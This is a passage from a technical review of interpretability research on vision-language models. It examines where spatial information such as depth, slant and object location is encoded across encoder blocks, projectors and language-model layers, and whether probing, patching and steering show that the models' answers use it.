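| Pedestrian's side of the road | Up to 76%, for Ovis2.5 | Near perfect at short distances | Rises in the middle layers, also at longer distances |
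| Pedestrian's orientation | Low | Partly readable at 5 m | Low |

Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the main bottleneck at long distances, because the gap between near and far objects appears there. Averaging could cause much of this gap by diluting the signal from small objects. They report that the pedestrian at 30 m measures 49×92 pixels in a 1920×1080 image, or 0.2% of its area. Area shrinks with the square of distance, so the pedestrian would take up about 8% of the image at 5 m and 0.08% at 50 m, a hundredfold difference.

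The language model doesn't depend on the average, since attention can pick out a few tokens. This may be why the presence of a pedestrian at 50 m becomes more readable in its layers. In Ovis2.5, accuracy above chance increases by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model. But the language model doesn't recover the blinker from 20 m onwards either, which suggests that the encoder has lost the detail or never had enough pixels to represent it.

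The projector makes little difference in most cases. It slightly lowers counting scores in Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, but the language model then makes up the loss. In InternVL3.5 it is a strong bottleneck for orientation, even though it doubles the vector width from 1,024 to 2,048, so wider vectors don't guarantee a better probe. Information can also pass through the projector without becoming readable in later layers. In Ovis2.5, the left and right averages distinguish orientations well at short distances, but probes in the language model do not.

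### What happens to image tokens after projection

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, argue that the language model hardly changes image tokens. In PaliGemma-3B, they compared each image token before and after each of the language model's 18 layers. The cosine similarity stayed high for the first ten layers and then declined gradually, to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. If the language model reworked the tokens more thoroughly, it might restore geometry that the encoder had made hard to read.

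They also copied image tokens from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 of the same run. They measured the change in next-token probabilities as KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. It averaged 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 when they copied the text tokens instead. They take this as proof that the image tokens undergo little or no transformation.

The contrast partly follows from the design. The model computes its output from one of the text tokens, so replacing that token just before the end is bound to change the prediction. Image tokens can affect the output only if text tokens still attend to them, and few layers remain for that after layer 15. When Shanbhag and colleagues copied early image tokens into the middle layers, where more computation remains, the divergence was 0.89. A small effect near the end may therefore mean that the model has already extracted the image information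 it uses.

High cosine similarity can also result from the length of the vectors. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found that projected image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 have lengths between 10 and 1,000, while text tokens have lengths of about 0.3 to 1. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 10 to an image token of length 100, the cosine similarity before and after is

100 / √(100² + 10²) ≈ 0.995

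The same addition to a text token of length 1 gives 0.10. If PaliGemma's image tokens are similarly long, they will look stable even when the layers add as much to them as to text tokens.

A quantity can also disappear from a token while the token's vector barely changes. If slant accounts for a component of length 2 in a token of length 100, removing it completely leaves a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the original. The results for PaliGemma are therefore compatible with slant surviving all 18 layers or vanishing in the first. But they make it less likely that the language model rebuilds whole image tokens, which makes the choice of encoder features more important.

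### Feeding the language model from earlier blocks

The most direct way to use mid-encoder geometry is to connect the projector to a middle block. In *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained 24 versions of a LLaVA-style model, each using features from a different block (numbered from 1) of a CLIP encoder. They kept the encoder frozen and used a small, 1.4-billion-parameter language model.

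The test that most directly measures distance is the 3-D part of CV-Bench. Its 1,200 questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera or to a third object, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers repeated the training for selected blocks with larger datasets, the largest of which included extra questions on counting and spatial relations.

| Examples in the second training stage | 18th block | 23rd block | 24th block |
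|---|---|---|---|
| 665,000 | 53.42% | 50.50% | 53.58% |
| 737,000 | 51.17% | 48.58% | 49.25% |
| 1 million | 51.83% | 53.00% | 52.92% |

The 18th block scores higher than the 23rd, the usual choice in LLaVA models, on the two smaller training sets but not on the largest. With 1,200 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so most of these differences could be chance. The evidence is slightly stronger in the full series for the smallest training set, where the 17th to 20th blocks average 54.2% and the last four average 51.4%. Even so, a model that answers 54% of two-option questions correctly makes very little use of distance.

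Chen and colleagues emphasise larger gains for middle blocks, such as the 18th block's 3-point advantage over the 23rd on CV-Bench as a whole. The 18th block's advantage over the last block, which scores 46.68%, is only 0.6 points. They also find that reading text in images requires deep blocks, so replacing the usual features with those from a middle block makes the model worse at it. When features from the 18th and 23rd blocks were joined, the 3-D score was 53.67%, hardly different from the 53.42% for the 18th alone, and scores for reading text were higher than with either block alone.

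Qi and colleagues fed LLaVA-1.5 features from the 12th, 16th and 20th blocks together with those from the 24th, and scaled the image-token vectors down to the length of text-token vectors. On their own test of coloured shapes, with questions such as whether a circle is below a square, scaling alone raised accuracy from 56.6% to 59.3%, and adding the extra blocks raised it to 64.8%. But on the 2-D part of CV-Bench, scaling alone reached 59.9%, and adding the blocks lowered this to 58.7%.

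Qi and colleagues argue that scaling helps because image tokens with large norms obscure position information in attention. But the language model in LLaVA-1.5 rescales each token to a standard size before attention reads it, so a large norm cannot have that effect directly. A more plausible explanation is that each layer adds too little to change such a token much. Their test also concerns positions in the picture, which the model doesn't have to infer from depth cues. They acknowledge that they mainly evaluated 2-D tasks.

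Standard benchmarks may not be sensitive enough to show a benefit for geometry. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the order of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens, accuracy on the 2-D part of CV-Bench fell by only 0.3 points. Averaging all 576 tokens into one and retraining the model lowered scores by at most 8.5% on the three benchmarks they tested. A model can evidently answer many of these questions from the kinds of objects in the picture, so a better signal for distance would make little difference to its score.

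### How DeepStack connects several blocks

Qwen3-VL uses features from both the middle blocks and the last block of its encoder. The last block's features enter at the language model's input, which Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) call the main entry in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*. Three later entries add features from the earlier blocks. Each has its own merger, which produces the same number of tokens in the same grid as the main merger. The model adds these to the image tokens after the first, second and third layers of the language model.

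| Qwen3-VL size | Blocks in the encoder | Blocks for the later entries | Block for the main entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B and 4B | 24 | 6th, 12th, 18th | 24th |
| 8B, 30B-A3B and 32B | 27 | 9th, 17th, 25th | 27th |

The table numbers the first block as 1. Du and colleagues number it as 0, so they give the later entries as 5, 11 and 17 for the two smallest models and 8, 16 and 24 for the others. Models of every size take features from near the middle of the encoder, where slant and field of view were easiest to read in Qwen2.5-VL. In the larger models, the last of the three sets of features comes from two blocks before the end.

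Other models use the name DeepStack for different connections. The original DeepStack model takes all its features from a single CLIP layer, and its later entries contain a higher-resolution version of the picture. IBM's Granite Vision has seven later entries. The first three come from intermediate encoder blocks, and the other four are further summaries of the last block. Only Qwen3-VL and the first three entries in Granite Vision carry mid-encoder features.

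### Which entry decides the answer

All the entries normally receive the same picture, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Du and colleagues therefore gave the entries different versions. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, inserted the blue version's features at either the main entry or all the later ones, and asked for the object's colour. They replaced only the tokens that overlapped the object, and asked about a second, unchanged object as a control. The 64 photographs had two objects each, which gave 128 edits.

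| Model | Answers changed through the main entry | Answers changed through the later entries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81 of 124 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93 of 126 | 0 |
| Original DeepStack | 6 of 128 | 80 of 128 |

The main entry also dominated in the other three Qwen3-VL sizes and in two Cosmos3 models, which NVIDIA developed from Qwen3-VL. In Granite Vision, the later entries had slightly more influence. At most four answers about the control object changed in any condition, so the effect was specific to the edited object. In the original DeepStack, the later entries contain four times as many image tokens as the main one, which might be why they dominate there, but the models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

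Qwen3-VL does use its later entries, although these photographs alone might suggest otherwise. Du and colleagues also made synthetic pictures with stripes and lowered the quality of only the main entry's picture. In Qwen3-VL-32B, later features with the wrong stripe orientation changed 20% of the answers when the main picture was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. Without this conflict, the blur caused no errors.

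The mild blur matters so much mainly because it strengthens the effect of the conflicting later features. On average, the log odds in favour of the correct orientation were 19.6 with a sharp main picture and 18.5 with a blurred one. The later features moved the score towards the wrong orientation by 8.8 when the main picture was sharp and by 27.6 when it was blurred. The net score therefore fell from 19.6 − 8.8 = 10.8 to 18.5 − 27.6 = −9.1, which favours the wrong orientation. If the effects of the main picture and the later features simply added up, the later features would have had the same effect both times, so the language model must combine the two nonlinearly.

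The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Reducing the colour in the main picture strengthened the later entries in all four models tested this way, but strong blur weakened them for stripes in Qwen3-VL-8B. Lowering the contrast of photographs barely increased how many of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers the later entries changed.

Giving later features more influence is useful only if they can also correct mistakes. When Du and colleagues blurred the stripes at every entry, the 8B and 32B Qwen models each lost 50 percentage points of accuracy. Restoring sharp later features recovered 8 points in the 8B model and 48 in the 32B model, but it recovered nothing for short text in the 32B model.

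The researchers also removed entries completely by setting their features to zero. The table gives accuracy on the object-attribute questions in GQA, a set of questions about photographs.

| Entries with image features | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Granite Vision | Original DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.50% | 72.75% | 73.27% | 79.50% |
| Main only | 72.20% | 71.90% | 51.60% | 77.85% |
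| Later only | 54.45% | 67.60% | 11.66% | 76.05% |
| None | 31.55% | 43.20% | 1.00% | 11.45% |

With only its later entries, Qwen3-VL-32B keeps 83% of the accuracy it gains from image features, and the 8B model keeps 56%. Features from earlier blocks can therefore supply usable information on their own, even though the main entry alone is almost enough for these questions. Some of the low scores occur because zeros are an unusual input. When the researchers filled Granite Vision's main entry with its average features instead of zeros, accuracy rose from 11.66% to 69.77%.

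### Whether DeepStack delivers mid-encoder geometry

None of the main experiments by Du and colleagues tested a metric quantity. The tasks covered colour, stripe orientation (vertical or horizontal), the position of a mark within a shape, text, and general questions about photographs and documents. Colour is a poor stand-in for distance because, if it is equally clear in the features of every entry, the later entries have nothing to add. Distance and slant tend to be harder to read at the end of an encoder than in the middle, so the later entries might contribute more to them. The stripe results make this conceivable, but blurring a picture differs from encoding a quantity less clearly.

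In Qwen3-VL-4B, the R² of Dan's probes for relative depth rose from 0.86 at the main merger's output to 0.93 at layer 16 of the language model. By that layer, the image tokens have also received features from the 6th, 12th and 18th encoder blocks through DeepStack. The improvement could come from those features, from the language model's own processing, or from both. A researcher could separate the two by setting the DeepStack features to zero and fitting the probes again. If the R² at layer 16 fell back to about 0.86, the extra depth information would have come through DeepStack. Theodoridis and colleagues probed Qwen3-VL-2B but omitted the outputs of the three additional mergers, so their results cannot separate the two sources either.

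The dotted surfaces of Zhang and colleagues would allow a more specific test, because they fill the whole picture and changing their slant doesn't move an object to different tokens. A researcher could feed a surface with an optical slant of 30° through the main entry and one of 55°, with the same sign and field of view, through the later entries. Probes trained on ordinary pictures would then estimate the slant from the image tokens before the first injection and after the third. A shift from 30° towards 55° would show that the earlier blocks' slant had reached the language model. The model's answer in degrees, produced in the same run, might or might not shift as well.

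## Whether the model's answer uses the quantity

Probes can read a surface's optical slant, the field of view and the sign of the fold from the tokens that Qwen2.5-VL's merger passes to the language model, but the model's answers barely reflect any of them. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B for the slant in their 400 test pictures, it gave only three different answers, one of them for 208 pictures.

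### The slant readout gap

Models from five other families also repeated a few angles, most often 0°, 45° and −45°. Changing the prompt did not help. The researchers tried everyday and technical wording, explained that dots look more distorted on steeper surfaces, and added four labelled examples, but median errors stayed above 40°. One model, Moondream, copied −23° from an example in the prompt.

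Zhang and colleagues tested whether the language model receives the slant by fitting a ridge regression to the average of the image tokens at its input. Across three models, the regression gave 333 to 354 different estimates for the 400 test pictures. They conclude that the geometry is available and that the language model discards it. But the number of different estimates is weak support, because a regression fitted to pure noise would also give a different number for nearly every picture. The design contains only 200 different slants, so a perfect estimator would give at most 200 different estimates.

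The model's errors are more informative. The table compares them with the errors that two simple strategies would make, which can be calculated from the test design if the test pictures cover all combinations equally.

| Source of the estimate | MAE |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers | 48.3° |
| Always 0° | 42.5° |
| Linear fit, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 14.5° |
| Linear fit, PaliGemma-3B | 10.5° |
| Linear fit, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10.2° |
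| Correct sign, average steepness | 10.2° |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers after fine-tuning | 4.7° |

The model's answers are worse than always answering 0°. The linear fits are much better, but, as with their R² values, none beats a strategy that uses only the sign. Comparing the fits with the answers therefore mainly shows a gap for the sign, which the answers get right in 50% of pictures, no better than chance. The better evidence of a gap for steepness is that the answers hardly change with the picture, although a separate probe recovers optical slant almost perfectly.

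### What fine-tuning recovers

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on labelled pictures using LoRA, which works like QLoRA but doesn't compress the model. They changed only the query and value maps in the layers that combine image and text.

| Passes through the training data | MAE | Different answers | Pictures with the most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.3° | 3 | 208 of 400 |
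| 3 | 18.9° | 38 | 114 of 400 |
| 10 | 5.6° | 70 | 30 of 400 |
| 100 | 4.7° | 171 | 10 of 400 |

After ten passes the error is well below 10.2°, so the answers must depend on steepness as well as the sign. Much of the remaining error probably comes from a few wrong signs. At 96.8% sign accuracy, about 13 of the 400 answers have the wrong sign. If each is off by about 70°, they add 13 × 70 / 400 ≈ 2.3° to the average error. The other answers would then be off by about 2.5°, close to the precision expected from the separate probes for optical slant and field of view.

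The model reportedly still repeats certain angles, but on a finer scale. Some repetition is unavoidable, because the training labels take only 200 values and each appears in several pictures. The model gave 171 different answers, which is close to the limit of 200, but an answer that occurs ten times is still too frequent. Testing the model on slants between the training values would show whether it learned to estimate an angle or to choose among 200 familiar labels.

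Fine-tuning shows that the image tokens contained enough information for accurate answers, but not that the original model used it, since training can create a new connection. Training only the language model also closed most of the gap for a car's own speed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that next-token training may cause the gap, though they call this explanation speculative. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so it doesn't depend on how far the wrong answers are from the correct one. If the correct answer is 42 and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 whether the other 0.9 goes to 43 or to 90. The loss can't fully explain the gap, because their fine-tuning used the same kind of loss and worked. A simpler explanation is that the original training data contained few pictures labelled with angles.

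### Removing one attention head at a time

Earlier research had found individual attention heads that copy examples from the prompt into the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a similar head caused the repeated angles. They tested all 36 × 16 = 576 heads in the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-3B one at a time, replacing each head's output with its average over all pictures and token positions and then running the test set. No replacement made the answers vary smoothly with slant. Most only shifted answers among the same few angles, and one made the model copy −23° from the prompt. Results were similar for the 784 heads of Qwen2-VL-7B.

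The researchers suggest that the repetition may be a property of many heads together. The experiment is also compatible with a missing connection between the image tokens and the answer. Removing a head can show that it was blocking a signal or forcing a particular answer, but it can't create a connection that no head provides. The fine-tuning result fits this second explanation, because query and value maps determine where a head attends and what it copies.

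### Location signals on object words

Changing an internal signal changes the model's answer about left and right. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, first located the signal using photographs and their mirror images. They asked the model whether one object was to the left or right of another, then copied activations from the mirrored run into the original one. Copying the activations at image tokens had a strong effect in the early layers of the language model, and the effect faded in deeper layers. Copying those at all the text tokens had a growing effect in later layers. Copying those at only the words for the objects, such as "dog", worked in a narrow band of middle layers.

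They then isolated the location from the object. They placed rendered objects at each of 16 positions in a 4×4 grid, asked whether the object was present, and recorded the activation φ of the object's word. The location vector for column i and row j is

Δ(i, j) = average over objects o of [φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o)]

where φ̄(o) is the average for the same object over all 16 positions. Subtracting it removes what the object is and leaves where it is.

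Kang and colleagues added these location vectors to the activations of object words for real photographs, choosing the location most likely to reverse the answer. The median reversal rate across 11 models was 64.4%, compared with 29.5% for noise vectors of the same length, so the location vectors do more than cause general disruption. However, the researchers scaled the vectors to five times the length of the original activation. If a vector of that length is perpendicular to the activation, the sum has a cosine similarity of only 1/√26 ≈ 0.20 to the original. The experiment shows that a very strong location signal can determine the answer, but it is less certain that a signal of normal size does.

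The models' mistakes offer some evidence that their answers use location information. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaMA-3.2, wrong answers tended to occur when the object words carried the wrong location. For these questions, the error often seems to arise before the language model turns the location into an answer, whereas for slant the tokens contain the information but the answer doesn't use it. Extra training on the location vectors also helped Qwen2-2B, which reached 91% accuracy on real photographs, compared with 85% after the same number of steps without it.

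These findings don't readily extend to depth. In LLaVA-1.5, location vectors that differed only in height also changed answers about "front" and "behind", so the model may use height in the picture as a stand-in for depth. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect, pairing "above" with "front" in one place and with "behind" in another. The second pairing would be expected for objects on the ground.

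### Strips of the image

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, traced the model's information about left and right back to the vision encoder. In their simplest test, a picture shows three squares in a row, and the model has to name the colour of the square next to a given one. For example, the squares are red, green and blue from left to right, and the model has to name the colour to the left of green. A second picture swaps red and blue. The researchers replace the tokens around the red square in the first picture, where it is on the left, with the tokens around the red square in the second, where it is on the right. They do the same for blue.

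When the researchers copied whole vertical strips of tokens in Qwen2-VL-7B, either at the language model's input or in any layer up to the 24th, the answer switched from red to blue. This changed only the location that the encoder had stored in the tokens, and every position in the token grid kept its colour. Copying only the tokens on the squares did not reliably change the answer. A probe trained on the squares' tokens also recognised left, middle and right in the background above and below them. The encoder therefore spreads information about the order of objects over much of the picture, and a patch limited to the objects leaves most of it in place.

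The two patches also differ in size. In this model, a square covers 2×2 tokens and a strip is four tokens wide. If the strips span the full height of the 12×12 grid, the larger patch replaces 12 times as many tokens as the smaller one. Copying the strips without the squares would show how much the background contributes on its own.

The language model can also work out the order on its own. When Cui and colleagues removed the order from the image tokens but kept the colours, the model still answered above chance. Copying only the squares in layers 11 to 20 then changed its answers.

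Kang and colleagues emphasise object words, while Cui and colleagues find that image tokens matter until late in the model. The form of the question may explain much of this difference. "Is the dog to the left of the cat?" names both objects, so the words for them can hold both locations. "Which colour is to the left of green?" does not name the answer, so the model has to find it in the image tokens.

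Cui and colleagues also added their probes' directions to every image token in photographs. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. They interpret the result as amplifying the encoder's location signal. But a vector that is the same for every token contains no information about which object is on which side, so its effect is harder to interpret than that of the strips. For this comparison, they also chose the strength of the addition separately for each picture, though they report that the gains persist when they choose it on other pictures.

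### Steering depth moves answers the wrong way

In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a readable signal depends on the picture. They asked where one object is relative to another from the camera's perspective, then repeated the question with a plain grey image. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each question has two options, so guessing scores about 50%. The probes read the last token of the prompt in the language model.

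| Relation | Probe | Answer, real picture | Answer, grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| Front or back | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The model's answers clearly depend on the picture for left and right, but it does better without the picture for front and back. Steering it towards "front" along the direction that separates the "front" and "back" labels made it more likely to answer "back".

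A model without depth information would score about 50%, so a score of 31.4% doesn't mean that the model lacks it. Something in the picture draws the model towards the option that the benchmark counts as wrong. Liao and colleagues suspect that the model and the labels follow different conventions for "in front", which can mean nearer to the camera or farther ahead in the direction the camera faces. If so, a model that judges depth correctly will score below chance. A probe can't detect the mismatch because it learns whatever labels it receives, and steering towards those labels will then reverse the answers.

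The same model's results on other tests are consistent with this. It scored 99.5% on judging whether one object is in front of or behind another in close-up photographs, and 72.8% on judging which of two objects is closer to the camera. Liao and colleagues argue that wording alone does not explain the result, because accuracy was still only 32.7% when they replaced "front" and "back" with "closer" and "farther". But if they converted the existing labels to the new words, any mismatch would have carried over. Checking a sample of the labels against measured distances would settle whether there is a mismatch. Until then, the result is best read as evidence that the answers use some depth cue with the opposite sign to the labels.

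The probe does best on above and below, yet the model answers these questions just as accurately with a grey picture. Amplifying the signal raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points with the real picture and by 19 with the grey one, so nearly all of the gain did not depend on the picture. Liao and colleagues attribute the probe's score to a habit of answering "above". But a fixed habit would be the same for every question, so it could not help a probe tell the two cases apart. The names of the objects could help, since a lamp is usually above a table. The activations may also contain visual information that the model does not use in its answer. A probe trained on activations from grey pictures would distinguish these possibilities.

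### A null result that the design makes likely

In *Encoded but Disconnected*, a separate study from the one on slant, Zhang (2026) examined how models answer questions about whether an object is in a picture. Zhang used the logit lens, a method that applies the language model's output layer to the activations of middle layers. In 68 to 91% of the errors of three models, at least one middle layer ranked the correct answer first. Patching these layers changed at most 1 answer in 50. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer has no causal role in the final one.

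The choice of donor makes this result hard to interpret. Suppose the recipient picture contains a dog and the model wrongly answers "no". Zhang required a donor picture that the model answered correctly and whose correct answer was the opposite, so the donor run also ends in "no". Copying an activation from the donor run into the recipient run counts as a success only if the answer becomes "yes", so even a patch that transferred the donor's answer perfectly would count as a failure.

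The signal may also be less informative than it seems, because the middle layers may lean towards "yes" regardless of the picture. That would explain why they favoured "yes" in 95 to 100% of cases where the models wrongly answered "no", but ranked the correct "no" first in fewer than 5% of cases where the models wrongly answered "yes". Similarly, adding the middle layer's prediction to LLaVA's output corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers and none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers.

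Zhang found one exception when patching single attention heads. Patching a head in layer 20 of InternVL3 changed 26% of the answers in one sample and 32% in another. In the second sample, random vectors of the same length changed 14%, so the disturbance alone may account for part of the effect. For Qwen2.5-VL, Zhang reports no changes in 12,600 attempts, but the numbers given (21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs) would make 100,800 attempts.

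### Why these experiments disagree

Results can differ even when researchers insert the same kind of signal. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, built location vectors like those of Kang and colleagues and asked ten models which quarter of a picture contained an object. Adding the vectors to the word for the object had almost no effect in the first layers, but in later layers it shifted answers towards the intended quarter. When the prompt asked for only a letter, the shift was up to 32.5 percentage points larger than with a random vector.

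The effect almost vanished in eight of the ten models when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". This is partly because Wang and Xu read the scores for the four answer letters at the first token after the prompt, before a model that reasons first would give its answer. When they measured at the actual answer in three models, the vector raised the score of the intended letter in all three.

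The measured effect of steering also depends on the choice of outcome. When the prompt asked for a description of the object's position, the vector shifted Janus-Pro-7B's next-token choice by 40 percentage points but did not change the accuracy of its full written answers. In InternVL3-8B, under step-by-step prompting, the vector raised the intended letter's score without making it the top choice, so a clear effect on the scores would be missed by counting only changed answers.

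| Study | Question | What the researchers changed | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Left or right | Object words | Most reversed |
| Cui and colleagues | Colour of a neighbouring square | Image tokens | Reversed with strips, not reliably with squares alone |
| Liao and colleagues | Front or back | Last token of the prompt | Opposite to the labels |
| Zhang | Whether an object is present | Full vectors at one token | Almost none |
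| Wang and Xu | Which quarter of the picture | Object words or last token | Depends on layer and prompt |

All five studies concern categories, which are easier to change than measurements. A model answers "left" rather than "right" whenever "left" has the higher score, so a large enough push can reverse the answer, as it reversed the probe's output in Alam's experiment. A larger push has the same result. But an answer in metres has to change by the right amount. A swap from 10 m to 15 m should raise the answer by about 5 m, and a swap from 10 m to 30 m by about 20 m.

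Swapping the depths of two objects in *CueClash* changed some answers about which is closer, but that question is also about order. To test a metric quantity, a researcher would insert donors at several distances and plot the answers against those distances. A straight line with a slope near 1 would show that the answer uses distance in metres. A single jump from "10" to "30" would suggest that the model distinguishes only near from far, and a flat line at 20 would resemble the repeated angles for slant.

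### Depth after training for robot actions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot, so distance affects its output without first being put into words. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou, 2026) compared Molmo2-ER, a multimodal model, with MolmoAct2-LIBERO, a version of it trained to control a simulated robot arm. It found that this training weakened the depth signal, though one might expect the training to strengthen it.

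The researchers trained a separate depth decoder on the image tokens after each of the language model's 36 layers, numbered from 0. The score, d₁, is again the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the target. The targets are estimates from another network, Depth Anything 3, not measurements. Before scoring, the researchers rescaled and shifted the predictions to fit the targets, so d₁ measures relative depth, not distance in metres.

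| Layers | Before action training | After action training |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8, average | 0.705 | 0.617 |
| 9–27, average | 0.701 | 0.606 |
| 28–35, average | 0.744 | 0.578 |
| 35, the last | 0.752 | 0.506 |

The action model scores lower than the original model at every layer, and the gap is widest at the end. The early gap may come partly from the encoder or projector, because the last stage of training changed the whole model and the probes cover only the language model. To find the cause of the late decline, Hackett and colleagues set the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 33 to 35 to zero and trained a new decoder. The final score rose from 0.506 to 0.584, which recovers 63% of the drop since layer 28 but only about a third of the difference from the original model. The same change in the original model added 0.015. Each result comes from a single training run.

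The score at the last layer exaggerates the loss that affects the robot. As in Chameleon, nothing uses the last layer's output at the image positions, because the network that produces the movements reads the keys and values inside each layer. But the decline begins earlier, in layers whose output the network can use.

Hackett and colleagues did not test whether the robot performs worse when depth is less decodable. The task may require only the position of the gripper relative to an object, or the model may encode depth in a form that the decoder handles poorly. So lower decodability after action training is not evidence that the robot's movements depend less on distance.

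### Steering a robot with a probe direction

To change a robot's movement through its activations, a researcher needs to know how the movement responds to them. A probe does not provide this. For a small change of size δ along a probe direction u, the movement changes by approximately

δ J u

where the matrix J describes how strongly each part of the movement responds to each activation. The probe gives u, while J belongs to the part of the model that produces the action.

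Suppose a probe accurately reads distance from only the first of two activations, so its direction is u = (1, 0), and the gradient of the arm's forward movement with respect to the two activations is J = (0.1, 2). Adding 1 to the first activation changes the movement by 0.1, while adding 1 to the second changes it by 2. Steering along the probe's direction therefore has little effect. J can also differ from one state to the next, so a direction that moves the arm forward in one position may do something else in another.

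When Liao and colleagues tried to correct Qwen3-VL-8B's front and back answers, steering along the probe direction didn't improve accuracy, but steering along a single direction trained on the model's answers raised it by 58 percentage points. This shows that the two directions can differ in a real model. Extending the MolmoBot study's steering experiments to distance would mean measuring how the arm responds to small changes in the activations, choosing a direction that changes both the probe's output and the arm's movement, and checking whether the gripper stops at the donor's distance.
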